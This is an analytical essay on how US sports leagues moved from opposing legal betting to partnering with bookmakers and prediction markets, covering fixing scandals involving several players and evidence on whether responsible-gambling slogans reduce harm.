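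Adam Silver succeeded Stern as NBA commissioner in 2014. That September, according to Kaburakis, Rodenberg and Holden's *Inevitable* (2015), he predicted that states short of money would inevitably legalise betting and said "we will ultimately participate in that". In November the NBA announced a partnership with FanDuel, another daily fantasy company, in which it had also taken an ownership stake. A few days later, on 13 November, *The New York Times* published an article by Silver in favour of legal betting. According to Kramer's *NBA Commissioner Adam Silver* (2015), he was the first commissioner of a major American league to support it openly.

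Silver first argued that prohibition had failed because people were betting anyway, through a "thriving underground business". He admitted that there was no solid data on its size but cited an estimate of nearly $400 billion a year. He also argued that gambling had become widely accepted. As GBH's *NBA commissioner thinks gambling on games should be legal* (2014) reports, he noted that most states had lotteries and casinos and that three had approved some online gambling. He also pointed to England, where sports betting was legal.

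He therefore asked Congress to let states authorise betting under federal rules. HuffPost reported that these would include licences for bookmakers, mandatory reports of unusual movements in the odds, and ways to exclude people with gambling problems.

Silver kept the leagues' concern about integrity but used it to argue for legal betting. NESN's *Adam Silver Voices Support For Legalized Sports Betting In NYT Op-Ed* (2014) quotes him as writing that any new approach "must ensure the integrity of the game". A licensed bookmaker can report a bet on a fixed game, but the league may never hear of one placed with an illegal bookmaker. New Jersey's lawyer had put much the same idea to Emmert two years earlier.

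The proposal to exclude problem gamblers was also more specific about protecting bettors than the 2012 declarations had been. As the NBA softened its stance on legal betting, it said more about harm to bettors. This makes sense because a league that wants an activity banned has no reason to list safeguards for it.

State governments had already made a similar change. For decades their police and prosecutors pursued the operators of "numbers" games, illegal lotteries in which people bet small sums on a few digits. From the 1960s, states began to sell lottery tickets themselves, and many later offered daily games much like the ones they had prosecuted. They kept their laws against private operators, so they could still condemn illegal gambling while advertising their own. In a 1995 speech, *The Explosive Growth of Gambling in the United States*, Senator Paul Simon told the Senate that state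 and local governments and Indian tribes were turning to legal gambling because they were "desperate for revenue". The leagues had once refused lottery advertising, but by 2014 they were licensing their names to lotteries, a former NBA executive told Sports Business Daily (*Silver's column an effort to clarify NBA stance*, 2014).

### Why Silver wrote when he did

The NBA may have changed its position because it had just bought into FanDuel, a company close to betting. An industry source told Sports Business Daily that the investment and Silver's article were unrelated, and that Silver wrote because journalists and others had asked how his earlier remarks fitted with the New Jersey lawsuit. This is plausible, since the case was due back in court on 20 November, but the source is anonymous and the lawsuit explains only why Silver wrote that week. He had supported legal betting before the FanDuel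 announcement, and in September he had already linked legalization to the NBA's participation.

The Christian Science Monitor's *The air ball in NBA's call for sports gambling* noted that Silver's article did not say whether the NBA would take a share of betting revenue. Dan Etna, a sports lawyer quoted by Sports Business Daily, thought Silver wanted to "get in front" so the league could earn money from betting.

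Meanwhile the NBA kept suing New Jersey, which had passed a second betting law that October. On 24 October, a federal judge temporarily blocked the law, finding that association with gambling stigmatised the leagues. The judge made the block permanent on 21 November, eight days after Silver's article. Etna called the NBA's position "double dribbling", a basketball foul.

The NBA could defend both positions because Silver wanted Congress to set national rules before individual states acted. A federal law would also have given the leagues one legislature to lobby instead of fifty. Kaburakis and colleagues argued that the lawsuit was really about control over games, data and future revenue. This explanation fits the NBA well but the NFL less well, because Goodell still opposed any new betting at that point.

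### Murphy and the integrity fee

In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down PASPA in *Murphy v. NCAA*. It relied on the rule that Congress may not "commandeer" the states by ordering them to make or enforce laws. The Court agreed with New Jersey that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is no different from ordering it to pass one. It did not decide whether betting harms sport. Congress could still regulate betting directly, but unless it did, each state was free to decide.

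The NBA and MLB prepared for legal betting while they were still in court to keep it illegal in New Jersey. In January 2018, an NBA executive asked New York state senators for an "integrity fee" on legal bets. The two leagues wanted up to 1% of all money staked, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The NBA and MLB quietly hustle for a cut* (2018). They drafted a model law that would also give them a veto over types of bet and control of official data, and they hired more than 80 lobbyists in over a dozen states.

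A fee of 1% of stakes is large relative to what bookmakers keep, because they pay most of the stakes back to winners. People bet about $158 million in Nevada on the 2018 Super Bowl, and bookmakers kept $1.17 million. A 1% fee would have been $1.58 million, more than they kept. This is an extreme example, because the bookmakers' share of the stakes on a single game depends heavily on who wins. A New York senator proposed a fee of 0.25% of stakes, capped at 2% of bookmakers' revenue, and expected it to bring the leagues $2 million to $8 million a year.

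The NBA argued that legal betting would require it to spend more on monitoring, investigations and education. This was reasonable, but it would justify only a fee based on those costs. Adam Silver, the NBA's commissioner, also said the league deserved a share for creating the product: "So call it a royalty; call it an integrity fee." Stephen Sweeney, the president of New Jersey's Senate, objected that a league with a stake in the volume of betting had an "anti-integrity" incentive. Keith Whyte of the National Council on Problem Gambling complained that the leagues had called for consumer protection only in general terms, without asking for specific funding.

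The leagues could expect more from other betting-related income than from the fee. Spitz and Terry estimated that the NFL would gain $2.3 billion a year from legal betting, the most of any league, through media rights, sponsorship, merchandise and tickets as well as direct payments. The estimate may be too high, because the gambling industry funded it and wanted the leagues as partners. A league's harm-dependent revenue is also hard to measure. If fans watch more football because they have bet on it, part of the resulting money reaches the NFL through broadcasters, and the NFL's accounts would not identify it as income from betting.

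### Which came first

| League | Commissioner in 2012 | First public support for change | Compared with the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | Stern | Silver, September 2014 | Over 3 years before |
| MLB | Selig | Rob Manfred, early 2015 | About 3 years before |
| NFL | Goodell | Goodell, May 2018 | One week after |
| NHL | Bettman | Bettman, mid-2018 | Weeks after |

In early 2015, Manfred, baseball's new commissioner, said that he and the team owners needed to discuss their "institutional position" (Anderson, 2015). He also called for "fresh consideration" of legal betting, according to *Legalized Sports Wagering in America*. His statements were more cautious than Silver's article but much less hostile than the earlier description of betting as "evil".

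Goodell held out much longer. In March 2017, at the meeting where NFL owners approved the Oakland Raiders' move to Las Vegas, he said that they still "strongly oppose" legal sports gambling. He also mentioned "beneficial" aspects of Nevada's regulated betting, according to Legal Sports Report's *‘Standing’ Up For The Federal Sports Betting Ban*. A week after the 2018 ruling, he asked Congress for "core standards" to protect consumers and the leagues' intellectual property. *The NHL’s Gary Bettman was a sports gambling skeptic* (2019) reports that Bettman called the ruling the NHL's "a-ha moment".

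The NBA and baseball changed position before the ruling, so it can't have caused either change, though both leagues may have expected the law to be overturned eventually. New evidence about fixing is an equally poor explanation, since Nevada's bookmakers had been regulated for decades. Public opinion probably made it easier for the leagues to speak in favour of betting, but they all faced the same public, so it doesn't explain why they moved more than three years apart. New Jersey's voters had backed legal sports betting in 2011, and all the leagues sued the state anyway.

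The idea that expected revenue changed the leagues' positions fits the NBA best. In 2009 Commissioner David Stern saw an opportunity in legal betting, in 2014 his successor, Adam Silver, spoke of participating in it, and the league asked for a fee from betting before the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling. But all four leagues had some business with fantasy or gambling companies by the end of 2014, and two of them kept opposing legal betting, so a little revenue from these companies was evidently not enough to change a league's position.

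The two leagues that moved early had new commissioners, while Goodell and Bettman, who had testified in 2012, were still in office. A new commissioner can more easily abandon a position he never defended under oath. However, the pattern includes only four leagues, and Stern's remark in 2009 shows that the NBA's interest began before Silver.

The lawsuit also gave every league a reason to keep condemning betting, because praising it could help New Jersey argue that the leagues had suffered no injury. That reason disappeared once the Supreme Court ruled. The leagues could no longer keep betting illegal in states that wanted it, and a league that continued to oppose it could lose its share of the revenue.

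## Sports leagues as betting partners, 2018 to 2026

When the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in May 2018, the leagues first sought laws that would give them a share of every bet. Most state legislatures turned them down, so they sold bookmakers other things, such as official game data and the right to use league logos. Fox 29's *Pros shunned sports bets 1 year ago. Now, leagues are all-in* (2019) reports that league and team executives at an industry conference unanimously embraced a business they had recently fought. Keith Wachtel, an executive vice president of the NHL, said there that the ruling had changed his league's view "drastically".

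### The deals

| Date | League | Partner | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NBA, NHL, MLB | MGM Resorts | Official betting or gaming partner |
| 2018 | NBA | Sportradar, Genius Sports | Supply of official NBA data to bookmakers |
| 2018 | NHL | FanDuel | Sports betting and fantasy games |
| April 2021 | NFL | Caesars, DraftKings, FanDuel | Close to $1 billion in total over five years |
| October 2025 | NHL | Kalshi, Polymarket | Licensing agreements |
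| January 2026 | Major League Soccer | Polymarket | Exclusive licence |
| March 2026 | MLB | Polymarket | Official exchange, with access to logos and data |
| October 2026 | NBA | Kalshi, Polymarket | "Preferred" exchanges for several years, price undisclosed |

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out depending on the outcome of an event, such as a game.

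The NFL was the last major league to sign with a bookmaker. Front Office Sports' *NFL All-In On Sports Betting* cites an unnamed source with knowledge of the agreements, who said three bookmakers would pay the league close to $1 billion. In return, they could build their betting platforms into the league's website and app. The NFL had stopped opposing legal betting a week after the 2018 ruling, almost three years before it signed.

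### What the money is worth

The three deals brought the NFL a billion dollars over five years, which is $200 million a year, or about $6 million for each of its 32 teams. The league does not publish full accounts, but it took in well over $10 billion a year in this period, so the deals made up less than 2% of its revenue. The table compares them with Spitz and Terry's 2018 prediction that the NFL would gain a total of $2.3 billion a year from legal betting.

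| If the NFL's annual revenue is | The three deals are | The predicted total gain is |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.0% | 23% |
| $15 billion | 1.3% | 15% |
| $20 billion | 1.0% | 12% |

The middle column leaves out data sales and the teams' own contracts with bookmakers. The right-hand column relies on a forecast that the gambling industry paid for. The true share probably lies in the wide range between the two.

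Most of the difference between the columns comes from fans who watch more because they have bet on the game. Executives at the 2019 conference said that betting revenue was minor compared with broadcasting and ticket sales, and that they mainly wanted new customers. Scott Kaufman-Ross, then the NBA's head of fantasy sports and gaming, said that "the person betting on basketball is more likely to watch more basketball". Betting may not have caused any of that extra viewing, because keen fans are also the people most likely to bet. But David Bockino, a professor of sport management, also argues in *The NFL should just say it* that betting raises ratings and helps the league charge billions of dollars for television rights.

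A league could lose 2% of its revenue and carry on, so the small direct share weakens the claim that leagues depend too much on bookmakers' money to criticise them. Money may still have had much to do with the leagues' change of position. Once betting was legal, refusing a partnership would not have stopped anyone from betting, so even a modest payment could make accepting one attractive, and the value of extra viewing would add to the appeal.

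The leagues' revenue depends on betting but not on game-fixing. Fixing damages what they sell, so ending it would lose them no income and would probably gain them some. If people stopped betting, the leagues would lose the fees and some of their audience. They therefore have a financial reason to fight fixing and tolerate betting, and their public statements since 2018 have matched those incentives.

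### Integrity as a reason to regulate

Before 2018 the commissioners argued that legal betting would bring corruption and suspicion into sport. The leagues still give integrity (the assurance that nobody has fixed a contest) as their main concern, but they now use it to argue for legal betting. In October 2026 Kaufman-Ross defended the NBA's prediction-market deals by saying that if people are going to bet on basketball, "it's better for it to be regulated than unregulated", KSL reports. He said the league can see what is happening in a regulated market.

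Adam Silver, the NBA's commissioner, had made much the same argument in 2014, so the league did not invent it to justify these contracts. But in 2019 Kaufman-Ross gave the betting industry a different reason, that bettors watch more basketball. The two reasons are compatible, unlike some of ExxonMobil's private and public statements about the climate. However, the leagues use audience growth, the reason that involves money, less when they explain themselves to fans. Bockino wants the NFL to admit openly that gambling benefits it, because viewers are tired of betting advertisements and talk of odds, and their discontent could hurt the league's reputation.

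The NFL and MLB have called integrity their highest or first priority even after betting scandals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is anything real anymore?* (2025). This priority commits a league to very little, since it does not specify which bets the league would refuse to allow or how much fixing would lead the league to end a partnership.

### Four players

If the argument for regulated betting is right, licensed bookmakers should have noticed suspicious bets in the scandals that followed, and leagues should have been able to act on the information.

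The best-known cases involve "prop bets", which are bets on a detail of a game rather than its result. For example, a bookmaker may set a basketball player's line at 3.5 rebounds, and customers bet on whether he will finish over or under it. A gambler would usually need several players to cooperate to fix the result of a game, but he needs only one to fix a prop bet, because that player can leave early to stay under the line.

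| Player | Period in question | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jontay Porter, NBA | Early 2024 | Banned for life; pleaded guilty |
| Terry Rozier, NBA | March 2023 | Denies the charges; trial due in February 2027 |
| Emmanuel Clase, MLB | 2023 to 2025 | Denies the charges; jury deliberating |
| Malik Beasley, NBA | January to March 2024 | Has agreed to plead guilty; charge not yet public |

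Porter's case supports the leagues' argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that integrity monitors flagged suspiciously large bets on Porter, a player few people had heard of. The NBA banned him in April 2024 for giving bettors confidential information and for betting on games, according to Detroit Sports Nation's *Former Piston Malik Beasley Reaches Deal With Federal Prosecutors*. He had faked injuries so that "under" bets on him would win. His lawyer said he was addicted to gambling and deep in debt.

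The NBA took no action against Terry Rozier after someone flagged unusual bets on him around a game on 23 March 2023, when he played for the Charlotte Hornets and left in the first quarter. The league's investigation found no violation of its rules, according to Sports Illustrated's *Federal Prosecutors Allege Terry Rozier Accepted Bribe to Exit Hornets Game Early*. Federal agents arrested Rozier in October 2025. Prosecutors now allege that he agreed to take about $100,000 to leave the game early, and a gambler has told a court that he agreed to pay a player, whom a prosecutor identified as Rozier.

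Rozier has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers cite a text message in which an alleged conspirator asked someone not to tell "chum", which they say is Rozier's nickname, about "the bet". They argue that there would have been no reason to hide the bet from Rozier if he had been part of the scheme. Prosecutors reply that the messages were not about sports gambling, according to TAG24's *NBA star Terry Rozier makes bold new legal move* (2026). The NBA was right to clear Rozier if the allegations are false, so the case is evidence of a failure only if they are true and the league missed a fix despite warning signs in the betting market.

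Prosecutors allege that Emmanuel Clase, a star relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, fixed 18 individual pitches between 2023 and 2025, and that his teammate Luis Ortiz fixed two. Gamblers allegedly won at least $460,000. Prosecutors told the jury that the men used "chickens" and "roosters" as code words for pitches. According to KSL's *Fate of Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz*, the defence answered that the messages were about actual birds, because Clase is interested in cockfighting, which is legal in his native Dominican Republic. Both players have pleaded not guilty. On 3 December 2026 the jury said it had reached an impasse, and the judge told it to resume the following Monday, according to the Associated Press's *Jury in betting trial of Guardians' pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz* (2026).

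If prosecutors are right about Clase, gamblers exploited licensed betting platforms for about two years before anyone was charged. They would also have had help from a player on a $20 million contract, so high pay may protect athletes from temptation less than people hoped.

Beasley's case supports both sides. According to the indictment, he lost millions of dollars gambling and borrowed money from Ed Davis, a former teammate. Davis allegedly reduced the debt in exchange for fixed performances in at least four Milwaukee Bucks games. In one, Beasley's rebound with 1.1 seconds left won the gamblers their bets. In the last, on 21 March 2024, he was supposed to finish under his rebounding line but went over it. CBS Sports' *Malik Beasley indicted on illegal sports gambling charges* (2026) reports that Davis allegedly promised the losing gamblers more fixes, then backed out when news broke that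 Porter was under investigation.

Catching Porter may therefore have stopped a second scheme. But the public did not learn of the investigation into Beasley until June 2025, more than a year after the last of the four games. *Former Laker Malik Beasley agrees to plead guilty in federal court* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he will change his plea at a hearing set for 9 December, and that it is not clear which charges the deal covers.

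### More detection or more fixing

The betting industry says these scandals show the system is working, because it is much easier to catch cheats in a legal market than in an underground one. Critics say partnership and legal betting created more chances to cheat. The number of players caught does not show which side is right. Suppose players fixed ten bets a year before legalisation and the leagues uncovered one. If the leagues later uncover five a year, players may still be fixing ten, with half detected, or they may be fixing fifty, with the same one in ten detected.

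All four cases involve bets on a single player's performance, which is more informative than the number of cases. Nobody can profit from fixing a single pitch unless somebody offers a bet on it, and phones have made such bets quick and easy. Americans legally bet a record $148 billion on sports in 2024, more than 95% of it online, and prop bets, alone or combined, have become the bookmakers' biggest source of profit. This evidence strongly suggests that the range of bets on offer created opportunities for fixing that would otherwise have been rare, though it does not prove that fixing has become more common overall.

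The monitors also have a conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Nick Raudenski, a former federal investigator who runs an integrity consultancy, comparing them to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the companies that look for suspicious bets also sell the data bookmakers rely on. They can still report a fix, as Porter's case shows, but they have little reason to recommend fewer kinds of bet.

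Before 2018 the leagues had also predicted that fans would suspect fixing even where there was none. A December 2025 poll of 1,032 American adults by The Washington Post and the University of Maryland found that 66% were concerned that games could be fixed, as were 72% of those who had gambled in the previous five years. The poll was taken just after several arrests, so it probably overstates the usual level of concern, and being concerned that games could be fixed is weaker than believing that they are. Even so, the result fits the commissioners' sworn testimony from 2012 better than their leagues' current statements.

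### Limits on bets about single players

The leagues responded to the scandals by restricting some bets. MLB persuaded its bookmaking partners to cap bets on individual pitches at $200. At even odds, gamblers would need 2,300 winning bets of that size to make the $460,000 alleged in the Clase case, or 115 on each of the 20 pitches. The cap would make such a scheme slower and easier to notice, though a group with enough accounts could still try it.

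In October 2026 the NBA told bookmakers not to offer several kinds of bet for the new season, including bets on who wins the opening tip-off or records the game's first statistic, and "under" bets on players expected to play only a few minutes. The ban on these "under" bets would have prevented many bets of the kind placed on Porter.

These limits are the leagues' best evidence that partnership gives them influence, and they go beyond general statements about integrity. They also show that a league can reject some of its partners' products, which is unsurprising when the partners provide so little of its revenue. But the NBA did not restrict most bets on established players, which are far more popular than bets on a tip-off. By restricting particular bets, the leagues have also conceded part of the critics' case, because monitoring would be enough if regulated betting protected the game no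 matter which bets bookmakers offered.

College sport has also warned about betting while doing business with bookmakers. In March 2024 Charlie Baker, the president of the NCAA, called for states to ban prop bets on college athletes, and some have done so. In April 2025 the NCAA extended an agreement letting Genius Sports supply licensed bookmakers with official data from its championships, including the March basketball tournament. The NCAA can consistently sell data for bets on results and oppose bets on students. But it now earns money from an activity that its then president swore in 2012 would breed distrust.

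### Prediction markets as a second test

Prediction markets allow a second, better test of the claim that leagues change their safety messaging as revenue grows. In 2018 the law changed for every league at once and money followed within months, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The leagues all face the same unsettled law on prediction markets but have made different choices about taking the money, so their statements can be compared.

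A bookmaker's customers bet against the company, while customers on a prediction market trade with each other, buying contracts that pay out if, for example, the Dallas Cowboys win. The companies that run these markets argue that the contracts are "swaps", financial contracts that fall under the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and not under state gambling law. They operate nearly everywhere in the country, including states that have not legalised sports betting. They accept customers from the age of 18, while state-regulated bookmakers generally require customers to be 21.

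The NHL signed with Kalshi and Polymarket in October 2025. MLB had written to the CFTC asking for integrity protections, and in March 2026 it announced an agreement with the agency and a partnership with Polymarket on the same day. Polymarket agreed to work with the league to restrict contracts on individual pitches, managers' decisions and umpires' performance, as PYMNTS's *Polymarket Becomes Major League Baseball’s Chosen Prediction Market* (2026) reports. MLB commissioner Rob Manfred said the agreements would reduce risk "while providing fan engagement opportunities".

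The NFL raised concerns about prediction markets in December 2025 but softened its tone within two months, according to NBC Sports' *MLB strikes a deal with Polymarket*, a commentary that predicted the NFL would soon sign its own deals. In March 2026, the league asked Kalshi and Polymarket to stop offering contracts on single plays and on injuries. It entered the 2026 season with three bookmaking partners and no prediction-market deals (Florio, 2026). In September, it wrote to the exchanges again and publicly confirmed that it did not allow them to advertise. *NFL Puts Its Prediction Market Ad Ban on the Record* (Tupikova, 2026) notes that the ban had previously been known only from one anonymously sourced report.

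On 8 October 2026 the NFL asked the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case against Kalshi, siding with a state it had fought over betting for six years. CBS News' *NFL urges Supreme Court to decide if feds or states should regulate* reports that the league argued in a supporting brief that sports contracts are "sports gambling" and that delay would mean "increasing consumer harm and risk to game integrity". The league also doubted that the CFTC, with 543 employees, could police the market. On the first Sunday of the season, NFL-related contracts made up $1.8 billion of the $3.3 billion traded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NFL warns Supreme Court that prediction markets threaten game integrity* (2026).

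Eighteen days later, the NBA announced partnerships with Kalshi and Polymarket and an agreement with the CFTC. The exchanges must share information about suspicious trading, and the league can decide which contracts they offer on its games. The Straits Times' *NBA inks deal with Kalshi and Polymarket, citing safeguards* notes that the exchanges also received the right to use NBA marketing material.

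MLB and the NBA, which have signed contracts, describe prediction markets as something to manage with partners, while the NFL, which has not, describes them as gambling that harms consumers. This fits the claim about revenue, but a league that saw little danger would also be more willing to sign, so the difference in opinion may have come before the revenue. MLB's letter to the CFTC at least shows that it had concerns before signing and that it signed after obtaining some of the restrictions it wanted.

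The NFL's position could be a costly signal, since the league is giving up partnership fees and advertising. But it also has commercial reasons to object. Prediction markets compete for customers with the bookmakers that pay the NFL, although this interest is less clear now that DraftKings has a prediction market too. The NFL may also be waiting for better terms. EssentiallySports' *NFL Urges Supreme Court to Change States Regulation on Prediction Markets* reports that the league's commissioner, Roger Goodell, said in September that it did not have to be first and that "the best thing to do is be patient". A league source told ESPN that the NFL would accept federal rules if they took the same approach as the states' rules, according to Field Level Media's *NFL urges Supreme Court review of Kalshi betting case* (2026).

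The NFL has asked for bans on easily manipulated contracts, which protect the game, and for a minimum age of 21, which protects young customers. The MLB and NBA deals address the first concern. A year after the NHL signed, and more than six months after MLB did, the exchanges still accepted customers at 18. The NFL's objections will look sincere if it signs only once both demands are met, but if it drops the age demand to get a deal, revenue will be the more likely explanation.

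The exchanges use these partnerships to respond to the NFL. When the league questioned Kalshi's safeguards in October, the company said integrity was its top priority and cited its partnerships with the NHL, MLB and other sports organisations as evidence.

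## What "gamble responsibly" messages say and do

The sports leagues' warnings about betting mostly concern fixed games. But betting on fair games can also do harm, because most bettors lose money over time and some lose more than they can afford. Bookmakers usually address this harm with a short message such as "gamble responsibly", much as alcohol companies ask people to "drink responsibly".

### Debt after legalisation

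American states legalised betting in different years, so economists can compare household finances in places where it was legal with those in places where it was not. *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026) does this with credit reports and consumer spending records. Because people can drive across a state border to bet, the paper treats counties within 15 miles of a legal state as a separate group. It compares both these counties and those in legal states with counties at least 60 miles from any legal state.

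In the legal counties, the share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.71%. Only about 3.1% of the population took up betting. If those new bettors account for the whole increase, their own risk of falling behind rose by about 10 percentage points (0.31 ÷ 0.031), roughly doubling.

The results for the border counties are a reason for caution. These counties had about 15% as much extra betting as the legal counties, so we would expect late debts to rise by about 0.05 points, but they rose by 0.18. Goss and Mangrum suggest that financial distress spreads across borders more strongly than betting does. But something else may have been raising debts in the same regions, in which case the estimate for the legal counties is too high as well.

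Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, used a different panel of credit reports and separated in-person from online betting. In the version accepted for publication, they associate legal betting of any kind with a 0.7-point fall in the average credit score, and the arrival of online betting with a fall of about 12 points. They also found that online betting raised a person's likelihood of bankruptcy by about 25%, according to Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*. Because bankruptcy is rare, this is one more case for every 10,000 financially active consumers.

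The 12-point fall is hard to reconcile with Goss and Mangrum's estimate of about 1 point. They measured the median score, which can miss large drops among a few people. But if the average fell by 12 points solely because of the 3.1% who took up betting, each of them would have lost nearly 390 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. If the fall were spread over the 19% of Americans who said in a 2024 survey that they used betting apps, each would still have lost 63 points. States also choose when to legalise, and their residents' finances may have been changing for other reasons. Both studies found that online betting increases unpaid debt, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

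*Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024) followed 717,724 gamblers for five years. It counted gambling as "irresponsible" when spending passed a set share of a person's income. Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom* (2025) reports that legalisation increased spending on gambling by 369% and the rate of irresponsible gambling by 372%. The data cover only legal online channels, so part of the increase may come from people who previously used illegal bookmakers.

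Calls to the helplines of the National Council on Problem Gambling, an American charity, grew by 150% between 2019 and 2023, according to a summary of the same study. This is weaker evidence of harm, because betting advertisements often carry a helpline number and more people may have called just because they saw one.

### Who provides the revenue

Few public figures show how much bookmakers earn from their heaviest customers. The bookmaker PointsBet made 70% of its profits in the 2019 financial year from 0.5% of its customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Daily Citizen. That figure covers one company in one year, before most Americans could bet on their phones. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) also attributes most of the industry's profits to a small share of bettors.

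Suppose a bookmaker with 10,000 customers makes a profit of $1 million, divided as PointsBet's was:

| | Heaviest 0.5% | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 9,950 |
| Profit | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Profit per customer | $14,000 | $30 |

A message that persuaded every ordinary customer to bet 10% less would cost the bookmaker $30,000. Help that led five of the 50 heaviest customers to stop would cost it $70,000. As with alcohol, the seller loses much more money from prevention that works on its heaviest customers than from mild advice to everyone.

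The heaviest bettors are not always the ones harmed. A rich person may lose $14,000 comfortably, while someone else may be unable to pay the rent after losing $500. Revenue that depends on harm is therefore harder to estimate for betting than for alcohol, where researchers could measure everybody's drinking against the same weekly guideline. Still, some harmed customers are surely profitable. Money's *Credit Scores Fall and Bankruptcies Climb in States With Legal Sports Gambling* reports that in one study of online sports gamblers, 16% met the clinical criteria for gambling disorder and another 13% showed some signs of a problem.

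Online bookmakers can also identify customers in trouble more easily than brewers can, because they record every deposit and bet. McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur found in *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* that about 42% of the increase in overspending came from people who overspent in consecutive three-month periods. This repeated overspending was concentrated among people with lower incomes and those who had gambled online before the launch. A bookmaker could see much of this pattern in its own customer records and warn those customers individually instead of showing everyone the same slogan.

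### "When the fun stops, stop"

In 2014 four of Britain's largest gambling companies (William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power) founded and funded the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling advertising. The group called itself independent, although two members of its board came from the industry. In 2015 it launched the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", which companies displayed in their advertisements and shop windows. "FUN" was the largest word in the original design, and it was still larger than "STOP" after the group adjusted the sizes a few months later. When the group closed in 2020, the industry's main trade body took over the campaign.

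*When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Senet Group explained gambling harm in its advertisements, interviews and submissions to government. The group contrasted the "millions" who bet for fun with a small minority who had lost control. Its chair told BBC Radio Sheffield that the industry did not make people lose their homes, and that some people were simply "much more vulnerable to gambling, to drinking and so on". The group also told the government that voluntary measures could work better and faster than laws, which fits the model in which companies restrain themselves to avoid legislation.

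Van Schalkwyk and colleagues could not establish why the group chose this account, and their support for stricter public health measures may have influenced how they read the material. The campaign's omissions are less open to interpretation. They found no mention of depression, suicide, homelessness or domestic violence, or of which gambling products are riskier, such as whether a fast slot machine is riskier than a weekly football bet.

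The slogan also relies on bettors noticing that betting is no longer fun and then stopping. A gambling problem takes away that ability, and people with an addiction often carry on long after they have stopped enjoying it. A writer in the Yorkshire Post asked whether the authorities would let a tobacco company say "When the cancer starts, stop."

### Whether the slogan reduced betting

The Senet Group told the government that more than 80% of players knew its messages and that millions had changed their behaviour. Its evidence came from online surveys of about 2,000 adults each, in which people reported whether the campaign had prompted them to gamble more responsibly. The surveys did not measure what anyone bet. In 2018 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm. Neil McArthur, then head of the Gambling Commission, the British regulator,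 said he gave little weight to claims from "the same marketing team that invented it".

The psychologist Philip Newall and his colleagues measured betting directly. In one study of football fans who had bet online before, the slogan had little or no effect on how much real money they chose to bet. It again brought no benefit in further experiments with larger samples, higher stakes and more realistic tasks. In some comparisons, people who saw its yellow version bet a larger share of their money than people who saw no message. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* (Newall, Rockloff and colleagues, 2023) describes the results as consistent with a small backfire effect.

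The lack of benefit is the more reliable finding, since a small effect that appears in only some comparisons may be chance. The experiments may have missed a later benefit, because they recorded how people bet while a message was on the screen, and people who are still having fun have no reason to stop. A gambler in trouble might remember the slogan months later. However, the Senet Group claimed an effect on millions of people, and an effect that large should have been easier to detect.

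Researchers know even less about "gamble responsibly", which Australia long required. In 2023 Newall and colleagues knew of no research on whether it affects how people gamble or whether they seek help. An Australian eye-tracking study found that regular sports bettors rarely took it in. The phrase also implies that people who get into trouble have been irresponsible. *The impact of responsible gambling framing on people with lived experience* (Marko, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 Australian gamblers and six relatives. Many of the gamblers blamed themselves, and some hid their gambling because they feared judgement. Such shame may discourage people from asking for help, although 21 interviews can't show how common it is.

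### Messages written by governments

In March 2023 Australian governments made online betting companies replace "gamble responsibly" with a set of new taglines, including "Chances are you're about to lose" and "You win some. You lose more." Unlike the British slogan, these give the customer accurate information about the product. Taylor and colleagues found that 96% of the American gamblers they followed lost money. A company would be unlikely to volunteer such a message, because anyone who took it seriously would have a reason not to bet.

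Whether the taglines reduce betting is much less clear. The best evidence for correcting gamblers' beliefs comes from slot machines, where skill can't help. Newall and colleagues warn that sports bettors may reject such messages, because skill plays some part in sports betting and many bettors believe they have it. In *Affected others' perspectives on the burden, drivers, and prevention of gambling-related harms*, Ray, Grimani and colleagues (2026) contrast Australia's government-led campaigns with the British industry's slogans, but add that the evidence for gambling messages of any kind is still limited.

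Some government messages are as vague as the industry's. Marko and colleagues list "Embrace moderation", from the public gambling authority in Alberta, Canada, and "You've got the power", from an Australian justice department. They note that the second closely resembles "I've got the power", a school programme about smoking that Philip Morris sponsored in the 1990s. Governments also have a financial interest in gambling. American states collected nearly $3 billion in tax from sports betting in 2024, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026).

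### The NFL's campaign

In 2021, the NFL signed its three bookmaking deals and launched a campaign with the slogan "Stick to your game plan. Always bet responsibly." The league's charitable foundation also promised the National Council on Problem Gambling $6.2 million over three years, partly to modernise its helpline. The grant partly addressed the council's 2018 complaint that the leagues had not asked for specific funding.

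The grant was about $2 million a year, or roughly 1% of what the three deals were expected to bring in. A league as rich as the NFL could give that much whether or not it cared about harm to bettors, so the grant is weak evidence that it did. The money could still be useful, because a helpline can help callers whatever the donor's motives were. In the campaign, the NFL said more about harm to bettors than it had while fighting legal betting, but it made bettors responsible for preventing that harm.

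The advice to have a plan has more evidence behind it than the advice to be responsible. Newall and colleagues describe a study that compared 51 safer gambling practices among 577 gamblers. Having a gambling budget and setting aside a fixed amount were among the nine that best predicted low harm. In a later randomised trial, frequent slot machine players who received and followed such advice spent less and suffered less harm. Those who followed it may already have been the most determined to cut down. The researchers also thought people with a severe disorder would need stronger help. The NFL's slogan mentions a plan but gives no details of what it should include.

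### How well the defence holds up

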